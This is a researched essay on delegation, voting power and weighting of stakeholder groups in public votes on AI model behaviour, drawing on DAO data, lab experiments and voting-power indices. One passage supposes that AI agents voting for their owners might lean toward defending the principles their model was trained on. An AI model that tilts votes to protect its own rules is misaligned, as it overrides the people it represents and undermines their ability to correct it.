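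Some of this agreement with the majority may just reflect a habit of voting yes. In the study's statistical model, a person with one vote approves 69% of proposals and a person with 100 votes approves 76%. Most proposals were popular, so anyone who voted yes more often would have agreed with the majority more often.

The proxies' restraint did not clearly benefit outnumbered members, because proxies who avoid overturning majorities rarely help a minority win. Under a two-thirds rule, just over a third of voters can block a proposal, and proxies who lean towards yes also make blocking harder. If the persuasion question were a proposal to ban one-sided political writing, such proxies would weaken the ban's opponents.

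Delegators also seem not to have chosen proxies mainly by shared opinion. Before a delegation began, the delegator and the future proxy had agreed on 61% of the proposals both had voted on, compared with 51% for two random users. The 61% is well below the 75% that B's supporters needed in the earlier example of 1,000 people, though past agreement is only a rough guide to the next vote. These figures make random delegation look like a less extreme assumption.

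Beyond what the results measure, concentration led members to question whether a system with super-voters was democratic, and many of them stopped using it.

### Blockchain organisations

DAOs provide far more data. *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024) covers 18 of them, with over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, members delegated 17% of the tokens, and delegations clustered on the most popular proxies. Smaller holders were more likely to delegate than larger ones, and people who voted more often received more delegations.

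Hall gives more detail on these data, which run from 2021 to 2023, in *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, a summary published by a16z. (Hall advises the firm's crypto research team.) Proxies took part in only 33% of votes on average. Even the largest usually held a fairly small fraction of all circulating tokens. They cast a large share of the votes mainly because so many other tokens went unused.

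Hall also found that people who had voted often were more likely to delegate, so delegation attracted already active members more than it brought in people who would otherwise have stayed away. This matters for the minority because random delegation among voters with equal weight helps B more when the delegators would otherwise have voted.

Studies of delegated votes alone report much higher concentration. Messias and Ide examined five organisations up to June 2025 and found Gini coefficients for voting power above 0.94 in each. Thirteen proxies held over half the delegated power in Compound (a lending service), as did 16 in Uniswap (an exchange) and one in the Ethereum Name Service (ENS).

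The ENS figure may reflect the organisation's own tokens. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found that ENS had allowed tokens from its treasury to register for votes, and they cite an announcement of a veto account. If that account is the largest proxy, its weight came from the organisation and is weak evidence of whom members prefer.

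Even so, ENS is not a complete outlier. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) collected data on 52 organisations in October 2026 for *Systematizing DAO Governance*. In the median organisation, the largest proxy held about 42% of delegated votes and the ten largest held about 98%. The sample excludes organisations not listed on Tally, including those that vote entirely on other platforms.

Madhwal and colleagues also looked at quorums, the minimum number of votes that makes a decision valid. In about two-thirds of the 38 organisations they could assess, the largest proxy had enough votes to meet the quorum alone. The researchers stress that this is arithmetic and not evidence that anyone has taken control. However, a minority can sometimes defeat a proposal by staying away so that too few people vote, and this cannot work if one proxy can meet the quorum alone.

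### How much concentration delegation adds

Most of the inequality in blockchain organisations comes from who owns the tokens. Delegation seems to have added a little concentration in Compound, where 19 owners held over half of the tokens and 13 proxies held over half of the delegated power. This comparison is Messias and Ide's better evidence that delegation amplifies inequality. Their Gini coefficients do not show it, because the coefficients for token ownership were already above 0.99 in Aave, Compound, ENS and Uniswap, leaving almost no room to rise.

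In a broader comparison of 48 organisations with large treasuries, Pahari and colleagues found that the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power in 39. Delegation raised the combined share of the ten largest voters by more than five percentage points in a fifth of the organisations, and by 19.5 points in Gitcoin, the most extreme case. In about 40% of the organisations that allowed delegation, it made almost no difference.

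Rules about who may vote also concentrated power. Among the 36 organisations that required registration, members had registered only 21% of eligible tokens on average. Some organisations require people to lock up their tokens for up to four years to receive full voting rights and a share of profits. Many owners hand their tokens to an intermediary that locks them, pays the owners most of the profits and keeps the votes. Pahari and colleagues found that three such intermediaries controlled 53%, 57% and 65% of the votes in Curve, Angle and Balancer respectively.

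These owners gave up their votes to get income. Something similar could happen with an AI company's customers. If votes came with chatbot accounts, a business that managed accounts for thousands of employees might end up casting all their votes.

In a public vote with one vote per person, everyone would start with equal weight, so a proxy's weight would depend only on its popularity. The table gives a rough idea of how that weight might be distributed. It uses Messias and Ide's counts of the accounts delegating to each proxy and ignores how many tokens each account held.

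| Organisation | Delegations | Accounts that chose themselves | Share choosing the most popular proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | 114,467 | 29% | 5.8% |
| Uniswap | 49,635 | 92% | 0.9% |
| Compound | 15,052 | 83% | 2.3% |
| Aave | 6,259 | 77% | 5.7% |
| Nouns | 964 | 64% | 1.9% |

If every account had counted once, no proxy would have come close to a majority. Even in ENS, where most accounts delegated to someone else, it took 21 proxies to reach half of the delegations. These figures are approximate because one person can own several accounts. Still, they and the Pirate Party's experience suggest that a single dominant proxy is much less likely when everyone starts with one vote.

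### Delegating too much

People may still delegate more than is good for the group. Campbell and colleagues compared delegation with a theoretical benchmark in experiments that *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* reports in an updated form. In the laboratory version, 300 participants voted in groups on which of two boxes held a prize. Each person received a hint, which was right 70% of the time for experts and between 50% and 70% of the time for everyone else. Non-experts knew how reliable their own hint was and could give their vote to a randomly chosen expert.

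In theory, only people with very poor hints should have delegated. In the best equilibrium, non-experts would delegate 21.5% of the time in five-person groups with one expert, and 16.2% of the time in 15-person groups with three. Participants actually delegated two to three times as often.

In a group of five, two delegations are enough to give the expert a majority. If people decide independently whether to delegate, the expert gets a majority about 20% of the time at the recommended rate, but between 58% and 87% of the time at two to three times that rate. In a group of 15, the three experts hold about five votes between them at the recommended rate. With five delegations instead of two, they would hold eight, enough to decide the outcome whenever they agreed.

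Delegation made groups only slightly less accurate. In theory, a group of five will be right 71.7% of the time if everyone votes, 73.1% with the ideal amount of delegation and 70% if all the non-experts delegate. The observed differences were not statistically significant, so the researchers resampled their data 100,000 times. When voting by everyone and delegation gave different answers, voting by everyone was right more than two-thirds of the time.

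In a second experiment, people online judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They weren't told how accurate they or the experts were, and the researchers chose the experts by recent performance. People still preferred delegating to abstaining. One explanation is that having the option to delegate leads people to compare themselves with an expert, and they forget that everyone else is doing the same.

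*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* also describes a more encouraging experiment by Berinsky and colleagues, in which people who knew one another answered general knowledge questions and chose their own proxies. Votes tended to go to more competent people and did not concentrate on a few. However, the experiment covered few groups, and delegation did not significantly improve the answers.

The persuasion question is mostly about values, so frequent delegation is not a mistake in the same sense. But it would have the same effect on voting weight, and organisers should expect many people to delegate if they can choose a panel of experts.

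### Can delegators rein in a powerful proxy?

Grossi and Nitsche reply in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* that counting delegations overstates a proxy's power, because delegators can still vote directly. They argue for measuring expected weight instead, which is the average number of votes a proxy would cast if each delegator had some chance of voting directly.

Suppose each person votes directly with probability q. A vote delegated straight to a proxy then reaches the proxy with probability 1 − q. If the vote passes through other people, each of them must also not vote directly, so a vote d steps away arrives with probability (1 − q)ᵈ. The proxy's expected weight is one plus the sum of these probabilities for everyone who delegates to them, directly or indirectly.

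*Power in Liquid Democracy* concludes that passing votes along a chain limits power, contrary to the usual fear. That holds when people often vote directly. The earlier examples of a ten-person chain and a celebrity with 10,000 followers assumed that each person voted directly half the time. The table shows how many delegated votes a proxy can expect when people vote directly less often.

| Chance that each person votes directly | From a chain of ten people | From 10,000 direct followers |
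|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 9,000 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 9,900 |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for a busy platform. Of more than 3,500 issues over the whole period, the median Pirate Party user voted on eight, and the median user who had delegated at least once voted on 42. Some users joined late, so their chance of voting on any one issue was higher than the medians divided by the total. But with participation this low, a proxy's expected weight is almost the same as the number of delegations.

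The reply is stronger for important votes, as *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* points out, because more people vote directly when the stakes are high. Half of a proxy's followers might vote directly in a well-publicised vote on political persuasion, while hardly any might do so on a technical change to the same rule six months later. Supporters of B who want to limit a hostile proxy would need to watch both minor and major votes.

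Grossi and Nitsche also warn against limiting chains of delegation. People who can no longer pass their votes through a friend may give them directly to someone famous, and direct delegations lose less weight. This argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied don't allow chains, and their delegated votes are highly concentrated, as the argument predicts. However, unequal token ownership alone could explain most of that concentration.

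### Ways to spread delegations

Gölz and colleagues' idea of having each delegator name two acceptable proxies could spread votes more evenly, as a rough calculation shows. If a million delegators each choose one of a million active voters at random, the most popular voter will probably receive eight or nine delegated votes. If each delegator names two at random and the system always picks the one with fewer votes so far, the most popular will receive only four.

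The improvement from a second choice depends on people naming different proxies. If everyone names the same two celebrities, each ends up with half the votes. A second choice would probably help most if organisers encouraged people to name someone they know personally.

Another approach is to let people divide their votes among several proxies. Most of the organisations that Pahari and colleagues studied require an account to delegate all its votes to one proxy. The exception, the 0x Protocol, was also the only one where delegation made voting power less concentrated, though one organisation is not much evidence. Dividing votes makes sense for large token holders, who can spread their weight widely, but it would do less for members of the public with one vote each unless the system counted fractions of a vote.

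Website design also matters. By default, Tally lists the candidates with the most voting power first, which gives the leading proxies the most attention. Hall advises against this kind of ordering. Hall and Miyazaki found that online hubs for choosing proxies increased both delegation and overall voting, but more delegation does not necessarily spread voting power more evenly.

*Resilient Liquid Democracy* proposes encrypting delegations until voting closes, so that nobody can see which proxies are popular and choose them for that reason. People can also rank several proxies and add a ballot of their own in case none of them votes. In simulations based on real voting data, the design spread voting power more widely. When the most popular proxies failed to vote, it cut the share of lost votes from 26% to 3%.

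Lost votes can decide which side wins. In an example from the same paper, six of ten people prefer one option, but several of them delegate, directly or through others, to a popular proxy who then abstains. Five votes are lost, and the less popular option wins. Backup proxies would have prevented this, which is fair to the majority but removes one way for the less popular option to win. Delegations also become public after the count, so an employee who defied a manager's wishes could still face consequences.

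Some organisations elect proxies to a council and give them equal weight. Pahari and colleagues describe two, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO. Each has a council of seven members with one vote apiece, however many votes elected them, so the Gini coefficient for voting weight within the council is 0. But only seven people decide the result, so equal weight among proxies is not enough to reproduce a vote of the whole public.

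### When a few proxies decide

Suppose a million people delegate to nine proxies with equal weight, and each proxy has a 55% chance of opposing the persuasion rule, option B. The rule passes if at least five proxies support it, which has about a 38% chance of happening. If the million people voted directly, each with the same independent 55% chance of opposing it, the chance of it passing would be close to zero.

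| Number of equal proxies | B's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 9 | 38% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 101 | 16% |
| 1,001 | Less than 0.1% |

The number of independent opinions that decide the result matters for B, and the number of people who delegated has no effect. The earlier theorem about large groups assumes that the number of active voters grows, so a vote with a million participants but nine active voters counts as a small group.

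Unequal weights can further reduce the number of opinions that count. Suppose the largest proxy casts 42% of the votes, nine others share 56% equally and many small voters cast the remaining 2%, a pattern similar to the medians Madhwal and colleagues report. The largest proxy lacks a majority but needs only two of the other nine to support it. With p at 55%, that proxy would be on the winning side about 98% of the time, and B's chance of winning would be about 44%, almost the same as if one person decided alone.

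The ENS data suggest that popularity could have a noticeable effect even without unequal wealth. If each of the more than 100,000 accounts had counted once and every proxy had voted, a rough calculation puts B's chance of winning at about 20% when p is 55%. If all the accounts had voted directly, B would have had almost no chance. Delegation in a large public could therefore help the ex-ante minority far more than the random model suggests, provided that delegators concentrate on a few proxies.

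This gain would disappear if delegators all chose proxies who shared their opinion. With 55% of the public opposed to the rule, proxies who opposed it would hold about 55% of the weight, and the rule would fail however few of those proxies there were. B's 38% arises because delegators don't know, or don't care, how the nine will vote, and it also reflects uncertainty before anyone announces a position. If the same nine proxies decide every question about an AI model, and six of them usually dislike a particular group's views, that group may lose every time.

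The nine may not be independent either. They could be commentators who read one another's work, or officials of the same organisation, and so might act as two or three voters, or as one. This would move B's chance closer to 45%, but it would also make the outcome depend on the views of very few people.

### AI agents as proxies

Someone without time to vote might delegate to an AI agent instead of another human. Messias and Ide mention research by Shah and colleagues in which artificial delegates stood in for absent voters and made influence more equal over a series of votes. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* cites a similar experiment by Majumdar and colleagues, who used large language models to represent people who abstained.

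Human proxies in DAOs missed two-thirds of votes on average, while an AI agent could take part in all of them. The agent could also ask its owner about their political views before the vote, so it would be more likely than a celebrity delegate to vote as the owner would. If every agent voted as its owner would have, the result would be the same as if everyone had voted.

*Resilient Liquid Democracy* notes that if many agents run on the same model, the model's bias would affect every vote that passes through it. If a million people each had a personal agent with one vote, the Gini coefficient of voting weight would be 0. But if those agents all relied on the same model's judgement, they would in effect be one voter with a million votes. If they were split evenly among three models, they would in effect be three voters, each with a third of the votes.

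Even a limited bias shared by the agents could change the result of a vote. Suppose 55% of a million people oppose the persuasion rule and 45% support it, and every agent has the right information about its owner. Nine in ten agents vote as their owners would, and the rest follow the model's leaning, which favours the rule. The rule gets 45% of the votes from the first group and all the votes from the second, for a total of 50.5%, and passes. If the model leaned the other way, the rule would fail by a wider margin than people's opinions justified.

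A vote on AI behaviour raises an additional problem, because the model casting people's votes could be the one whose rules are under discussion. Its developer has trained it on a set of principles, which may include a position on one-sided political writing. If people want to change that position, their agents could be inclined to defend it, even if the developer does not interfere in the vote.

Organisers could test for a shared leaning by giving each major model the persuasion question many times with no information about an owner. They could also compare agents' ballots with their owners' answers, as suggested earlier for human proxies. If agents running on the same model differed from their owners mostly in one direction, organisers could require those owners to confirm their votes. They should also report how many votes came from agents on each model, since a count by account would show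 a million separate voters even if all their agents ran on one model.

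## Stakeholder groups of very unequal size

In the theorems on equal and dominant voting weight, each voter is a person with their own opinion. People who write about AI governance often think in terms of stakeholder groups instead. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, names seven: democratic institutions, civil society organisations, regulators, technical experts, affected communities, industry and academic researchers. An affected community could have millions of members, while the technical experts might number a few thousand.

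The mathematics still works if each voter is a group. But the theorems are about how likely a position is to win, and a small group may care more about whether its vote can ever affect the result. A change in the voting rules can improve one and worsen the other.

### Three ways to count groups

Suppose 100 people vote on the tutoring question. Fifty-five are users without young children, 25 are parents, 15 are teachers and five are child-protection workers. As before, each voter has a 60% chance of favouring option A.

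If everyone casts their own vote, a group's size affects only how many votes its members add to the count. This is the equal-weight case with 100 active voters, in which B wins about 2% of the time if the voters' opinions are independent. Random delegation would raise B's chance of winning a little.

The organisers could instead have each group cast all its members' votes as a bloc, perhaps through a single proxy. That would leave four active voters, with 55, 25, 15 and 5 votes. The users would hold more than half the votes, so this is the dominant-weight case.

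Each group could instead have one vote, whatever its size, just as each US state has two senators and each country has one vote in the UN General Assembly. This is the equal-weight case with four active voters instead of 100. If each group has a 60% chance of favouring A and a coin toss settles ties, B wins 35.2% of the time.

Either theorem can therefore apply to the same 100 people, and B's chance can range from 2% to 40%, depending on how the organisers count them.

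### Blocs with and without a majority

Gersbach and colleagues give a formula for A's chance of winning that works for any set of weights. It adds up the probability of every combination of supporters that holds more than half the weight, plus half the probability of every combination that holds exactly half. With blocs of 55, 25, 15 and 5, each with an independent 60% chance of favouring A, A wins 60% of the time because the users decide alone. Even if the other three groups all oppose them, the users win by 55 votes to 45.

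Now suppose the blocs have 45, 25, 20 and 10 votes. The users, with 45, win if any one other group joins them. If the users favour A, it wins unless all three other groups oppose it, which adds 0.6 × (1 − 0.4³), or 56.2%, to A's chance. If the users favour B, A needs all three other groups, which adds 0.4 × 0.6³, or 8.6%. A's chance is therefore 64.8%, and B's has fallen from 40% to 35.2%.

The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter can change the result. For each bloc, the other three can vote in eight ways. The users can change the result in six of these eight cases, and each smaller bloc can change it in two. The child-protection workers, for example, decide the result whenever the users are on one side and both the parents and the teachers are on the other.

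When these figures are converted to shares of the total, the users have half of the power and each of the other groups has one sixth, whereas with 55 votes the users had all of it. Kling and colleagues note that the Banzhaf index assumes independent voters, while the Shapley index assumes that voters have similar tendencies. In this example, both indices give the same shares.

Taking away the users' majority thus gave every small group some power but reduced the less likely position's chance of winning. Here, protecting small groups conflicted with protecting a minority position.

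Delegation between groups can have the same effect. Suppose a fifth group of 15 school librarians would abstain under direct voting but can delegate its votes as a bloc to one of the original four groups, chosen at random. The librarians choose the users one time in four, and the users then keep their majority. Otherwise, the users have 55 of 115 votes and need an ally to win. A's chance rises from 60% to 63.6%, as the dominant-weight theorem predicts, and the three smaller groups gain power.

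The equal-weight theorem also applies to groups. If four groups have one vote each and two more groups delegate to them at random, A's chance falls from 64.8% to 64.2%. But random delegation is even less realistic for groups than for individuals, because an association of librarians would presumably know what the teachers' union thinks about AI tutors.

### The same chance for B, different power for small groups

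The two aims do not always conflict. A change in the rules can matter a great deal to a small group and make no difference to B. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives an example with four blocs of 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the three largest blocs can outvote everyone else, so those three have equal power. The bloc with two votes has none, yet B's chance is again 35.2%.

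| Votes held by the four groups | B's chance of winning | Shares of power |
|---|---|---|
| 55, 25, 15, 5 | 40% | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 45, 25, 20, 10 | 35.2% | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 12, 9, 6, 2 | 35.2% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 35.2% | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

In the last three rows, the smallest group's share of the power ranges from zero to a quarter, but B's chance is exactly the same in all three for every value of p. An organiser who checked only whether the less popular position had a reasonable chance would therefore not learn whether the smallest group had any influence.

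A group's power also differs from that of its individual members. A member can change the overall result only if their vote changes the group's decision and that decision changes the overall result, so Gelman and colleagues multiply the probabilities of these two events. The table applies this calculation to groups of 45, 25, 20 and 10 people, assuming each group decides by an internal majority vote and everyone is equally likely to vote either way.

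| Size of group | Chance that one member changes the result: individuals vote | Blocs weighted by size | One vote per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 8.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| 25 | 8.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 20 | 8.0% | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 6.2% | 9.2% |

When the groups vote as blocs weighted by size, everyone outside the largest group has less power, by this measure, than they would as an individual voter. Only the one-vote rule gives members of the smallest group more power than individual voting does. People in small groups might still prefer a size-weighted bloc because it gives them a spokesperson and makes it harder for others to ignore them.

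Under the one-vote rule, a group can also gain power by splitting. If the child-protection workers split into two associations that always vote together, they have two of the five votes. They can then win with any one ally, and their share of the power rises from a quarter to a half. This resembles the attack with fake accounts described earlier, except that every person is real. An AI company could do the same by registering its engineers, sales staff and managers as separate stakeholders. Whoever approves the list of groups may therefore have more influence than any group on it.

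### How a bloc makes up its mind

The 60% figure for each bloc makes sense if a single proxy decides how the bloc votes and has a 60% chance of favouring A. It makes less sense if the members vote among themselves first. If 55 users each have an independent 60% chance of favouring A, the probability that a majority favours it is about 93%. That probability is 85% for 25 parents, 79% for 15 teachers and 68% for five child-protection workers.

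Larger groups are therefore more likely to favour A, even though every individual has the same p. This violates the theorems' assumption that all active voters have the same probability of favouring A. When the users dominate, B wins 40% of the time if one proxy speaks for them but only 7% if they hold an internal vote.

Blocs can also let a position win with very little support. If the users split 28 to 27, all 55 of their votes go to the option that 28 of them prefer. That option wins even if the other 72 people all oppose it. With one vote per group, 24 supporters can be enough if they form bare majorities among the parents, teachers and child-protection workers. This protects outnumbered people only if they happen to be in the right groups. The 27 users who disagree with the other 28 have no effect on the result, even if everyone outside their group agrees with them.

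The members' power also depends on how their votes reach the proxy. *Power in Liquid Democracy* extends the Banzhaf index to delegators by measuring how often a person can change the result by joining or leaving a group of participants. In its example, four people have one vote each and a proposal needs three votes to pass. If three of them delegate directly to the fourth, each delegator can change the result 25% of the time and the proxy can change it 50% of the time.

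If the same four people form a chain, the person at the far end has no power under the index, whereas a direct link to the proxy would give them some. Their vote reaches the proxy only if the two people in between also take part, and those two and the proxy already have enough votes without it. Child-protection workers could lose power in a similar way if they delegate to a local association that delegates to a national federation.

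### When everyone already knows a group's view

A group's position is often known before the vote. A company's staff may have announced that they want to sell the tutor, or a teachers' union may have campaigned against it for a year. In such cases p no longer describes a chance, because the group is certain to vote one way.

In the example with 45, 25, 20 and 10 votes, suppose the users have declared for A and the other three groups each still have a 60% chance of favouring it. A's chance of winning is then 93.6%. If the users have declared for B, it is 21.6%. The original 64.8% was a weighted average of these two figures, so it is of little use once the users' choice is known.

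The child-protection workers are the smallest group, with a tenth of the votes, but their announcement can also shift the result. A's chance of winning is 74.4% if they declare for A and 50.4% if they declare for B, a difference of 24 percentage points. That influence depends on the other groups still being undecided. If the users and the parents always vote together, the other two groups can never change the result, even though the Banzhaf index still assigns each of them one sixth of the power.

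Gelman and colleagues make the same point about US presidential elections, in which nearly every state casts its electoral votes as a bloc. The rules allow people in Utah to decide the result, but they are very unlikely to do so, because Utah would almost certainly vote Republican in any election close enough for its votes to matter. A group of AI users with equally predictable opinions would be in the same position.

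### When members think alike

If people decided how to vote independently, as the Banzhaf index assumes, percentage margins would shrink quickly as electorates grew. A state with four times as many voters as another would have margins about half as large. Gelman and colleagues tested this on state results from presidential elections between 1960 and 2000. Their best-fitting curve implies that the larger state's margins would be only about 20% smaller.

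They found similar patterns in elections to Congress, US state legislatures and national parliaments in Europe. They attribute these patterns to local, regional and national swings, which move many people's votes at once. To check this, they removed the national swings from the presidential results and regrouped congressional districts at random into imaginary states. Margins then shrank almost exactly as they would if people voted independently.

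Shared opinions could have the same effect on stakeholder groups, even when each person has one vote. In the first example, B has a 2% chance when all 100 people vote independently. But if the members of each group read the same newsletters and always reach the same conclusion, the 55 users vote as a bloc even though no rule requires it. B's chance rises to 40%, and the other 45 people lose all their power.

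Members of real groups will usually only partly agree. Parents might agree about screen time but disagree about whether a tutor needs supervision. Before choosing between individual and bloc voting, an organiser could poll each group to estimate how closely its members agree.

### A known split of 99 to one

Suppose a million people vote on the tutoring question. Ten thousand of them are parents who work nights, and all of them want the tutor because they cannot be at home to supervise. The other 990,000 all oppose it. The parents lose by 99 to one whether everyone votes directly or delegates to someone who shares their opinion.

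In this example, every proxy represents their delegators faithfully and nobody loses a vote, but the small group of parents still has no chance of winning. Voting as blocs would not help, because the parents' bloc would have only 1% of the weight. Even if delegation gave all the power to one proxy, chosen at random from all the voters, the parents would win only 1% of the time.

One vote per group would change the result, but perhaps too much. With only two groups, the vote would tie, and a coin toss would give 10,000 people the same chance of winning as 990,000. With more groups, the parents could still lose every time if no other group sided with them.

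The problem gets worse when one vote sets a rule that a model will apply many times. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) examines methods that combine people's preferences into a single decision rule, usually by averaging them. It cites earlier work showing that with two types of voter and two alternatives, averaging can produce rankings that almost never match what the less common type wants.

Suppose 90 people want a tutor to give short answers and ten want long ones, all equally strongly. The average preference favours short answers, so the tutor might give a short answer to every question. A proportional rule would produce long answers about a tenth of the time. Voting separately on each answer would not achieve this, because the ten would lose every vote.

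### How much weight should each group have?

Weighting blocs by size can leave small groups powerless. A long-standing proposal in the study of voting power is to weight each group by the square root of its size instead, which gives large groups less than their proportional share. Groups of 55, 25, 15 and 5 would then have about 7.4, 5, 3.9 and 2.2 votes. The users, as the largest group, would lose their majority and need at least one ally, and each smaller group would have one sixth of the power.

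Gelman and colleagues reject the square-root rule because it assumes an independence that their data contradict. They conclude that weights proportional to population are "basically fair" to individual voters and that square-root weights are unfair to people in large groups. This is convincing for the US Electoral College, where no state comes close to a majority of the votes, but much less so for four stakeholder groups. Their analysis treats a bloc's power as roughly proportional to its votes, which requires many blocs, none of them dominant. The approximation can fail completely with only a few blocs, as in their own example of blocs with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes.

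*Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021) allows for shared opinions within and between groups. The best weights in its model keep a council's decisions as close as possible to what the whole population wants. Unless opinions in different groups are completely correlated, each group's best weight is a fixed amount, the same for every group, plus an amount proportional to its population.

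The right size for the fixed part depends on how strongly opinions are correlated, which would be difficult to measure for a group like the users of an AI model. But even a small fixed part can matter. If each of the four groups received more than five votes on top of its original 55, 25, 15 or 5, the users would lose their majority.

*The Last Vote* does not use group size. Each of the seven groups proposes how much importance to give different risks. The framework scores the groups partly on their expertise and on impact, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The conversion formula is exponential, so small differences in score can become large differences in weight. If six groups had the same score and the seventh scored about 1.8 points higher, that group alone would have more than half the weight.

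If the framework averages the groups' proposals, one group holding most of the weight would do less harm than it would in a yes-or-no vote, because the other six groups would still affect the average. But if the same weights decided whether to launch a product, that one group would control the result. Whoever scored the groups' expertise could give a group that majority without changing anyone's opinion.

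People could also be given more weight when a decision affects them more, as Ade and colleagues propose. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) supports this as a way to stop a large group with little at stake from automatically overriding a small one that bears the consequences. It also warns that people can exaggerate their stakes, that some kinds of harm are hard to compare, and that measuring stakes in money can miss losses of dignity or rights.

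The choice of scale can decide who has power. Suppose the organisers agree that parents have more at stake in the tutoring question than the other groups. If they double the parents' votes, the groups have 55, 50, 15 and 5 votes. The users, parents and teachers then have equal power and the child-protection workers have none. If they multiply the parents' votes by four, the parents have 100 of 175 votes and decide alone. It would be hard to prove either number wrong. *The Axiom of Consent* recommends checking whether a decision would change under other plausible scales, and in this case it easily could.

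There is also an argument for giving each group its own votes, whatever its size. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* disputes the common view that federalism and similar institutions depart from democracy. If political equality includes the power people get from belonging to a larger group, a persistent minority may need institutions that limit the majority. This supports giving some extra weight to a group that keeps losing. It gives less support to equal votes for every listed group, because some of the smallest, such as an AI company's managers, may already have more influence than anyone else.

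On questions with a correct answer, more reliable groups should have more weight, and delegation could provide it. In *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, Zhang and Grossi consider two more accurate voters and three less accurate ones, with the same accuracies as in Shapley and Grofman's example. If voters can delegate only whole votes, the group does best when one of the less accurate voters delegates to one of the more accurate ones, which makes it right 91.8% of the time. If voters can divide their votes, each of the less accurate three should keep about 36% and split the rest between the other two, which raises the group's accuracy to 92.7%, the maximum possible. The improvement is small, and it requires everyone to agree on which groups are more reliable.

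### An experiment with unequal voting power

Inclusive.AI, a team that OpenAI funded in 2023, ran the closest experiment to a vote on AI behaviour with unequal weights. For *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2025), Sharma, Potter and colleagues recruited 114 generative AI users in the United States. Participants considered how a model had interpreted a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and then with one another, and voted on what the developers should do next.

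Participants received tokens to divide among four options: keep the current model, have it provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions and sentiment. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions without telling them which. In two conditions everyone had the same number of tokens, and in the other two, 20% of the people held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

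The conditions also differed in how tokens became votes. Under weighted voting, each token counted as one vote. Under quadratic voting, a person's votes for an option equalled the square root of the tokens they gave it, so four tokens gave two votes. The table shows the share of their tokens that people gave to each option, on average.

| Condition | Keep the current model | More specific facts | User feedback | Speakers' emotions |
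|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 8.1% | 43.0% | 15.2% | 26.0% |
| Quadratic, 20% of people hold 80% | 11.9% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 30.8% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 11.9% | 39.4% | 19.0% | 29.3% |
| Weighted, 20% of people hold 80% | 14.0% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 24.2% |

The rows do not add up to 100%, perhaps because some people left tokens unused. The option for more specific facts came first in every condition, though only narrowly under quadratic voting with unequal tokens.

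The gap between the feedback and emotions options was narrower when tokens were unequal, and Sharma and colleagues conclude from this that the people with most of the tokens influenced the outcome. The table does not support this conclusion, because it averages individual allocations and so gives a person with many tokens no more weight than anyone else. Suppose two people hold 40 tokens each and want the model to analyse emotions, while eight people hold 2.5 tokens each and want more facts. The average allocation would be 80% for facts, even though 80% of the tokens would go to emotions. The published table has no results weighted by tokens, so readers can't tell from it whether the unequal tokens changed which option won.

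The differences are also small for groups of 27 to 30 people who varied widely in their choices. Even the largest, the fall from 43.0% to 32.7% for more specific facts under quadratic voting, could be due to chance.

The evidence about people's perceptions is stronger. Participants with equal tokens rated political equality about 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale than those with unequal tokens. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even across the ten aspects of democracy that the researchers measured.

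It is less clear what the participants were rating. According to the survey that Sharma and colleagues included in an earlier version of the paper, political equality covered the statements that wealthy individuals have no more political influence than ordinary citizens and that all ethnic and religious groups have equal rights and influence. Neither statement mentions the vote, so some participants may have been thinking about American politics in general. Satisfaction with the voting process followed a different pattern and was highest, at 4.17 out of 5, under quadratic voting with unequal tokens.

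Nobody in the experiment could delegate, so it did not test liquid democracy. It also had no dominant voter. If six people in a group of 30 share 80% of the tokens equally, each has about 13%, far from a majority. In a weighted yes-or-no vote with p at 60%, this distribution would lower A's chance of winning from about 86% to 78%. If one person held a majority of the tokens, that chance would fall to 60%.

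The participants' party loyalties show how bloc voting can make a group's power very different from its size. The participants included 58 Democrats, 28 independents, 25 Republicans and three Libertarians. If each group had voted as a bloc on a yes-or-no question, the Democrats would have decided every result with 50.9% of the votes. If two of the Democrats had been independents instead, the Democrats would have needed another group's support to win. Any of the other groups could have provided it, so the three Libertarians would have had as much power as the 25 Republicans or the 30 independents.

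## Rules that protect outnumbered groups directly

Delegation helps outnumbered people only when votes happen to accumulate with delegates who take their side. Other voting rules are designed to protect outnumbered people, and Anthropic has used one to choose principles for a chatbot.

### Agreement across groups

In their 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ranked the public's statements by a score from the Polis platform. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents the score as a defence against the "tyranny of the majority".

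The software first sorts people by how they vote. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain, it places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into two to five groups. For each group, it then estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement:

estimated agreement = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

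The added numbers set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted. Multiplying the groups' estimates together gives the score.

Suppose one group has 900 people, another has 100, and everyone votes on two principles. In the large group, 90% support the first principle, as do 10% of the small group, for a total of 820 people. The second principle is supported by 60% of each group, or 600 people. Multiplying the two groups' support rates gives 0.09 for the first principle and 0.36 for the second, and the exact formula gives 0.097 and 0.359. The second principle therefore ranks far higher, despite having 220 fewer supporters.

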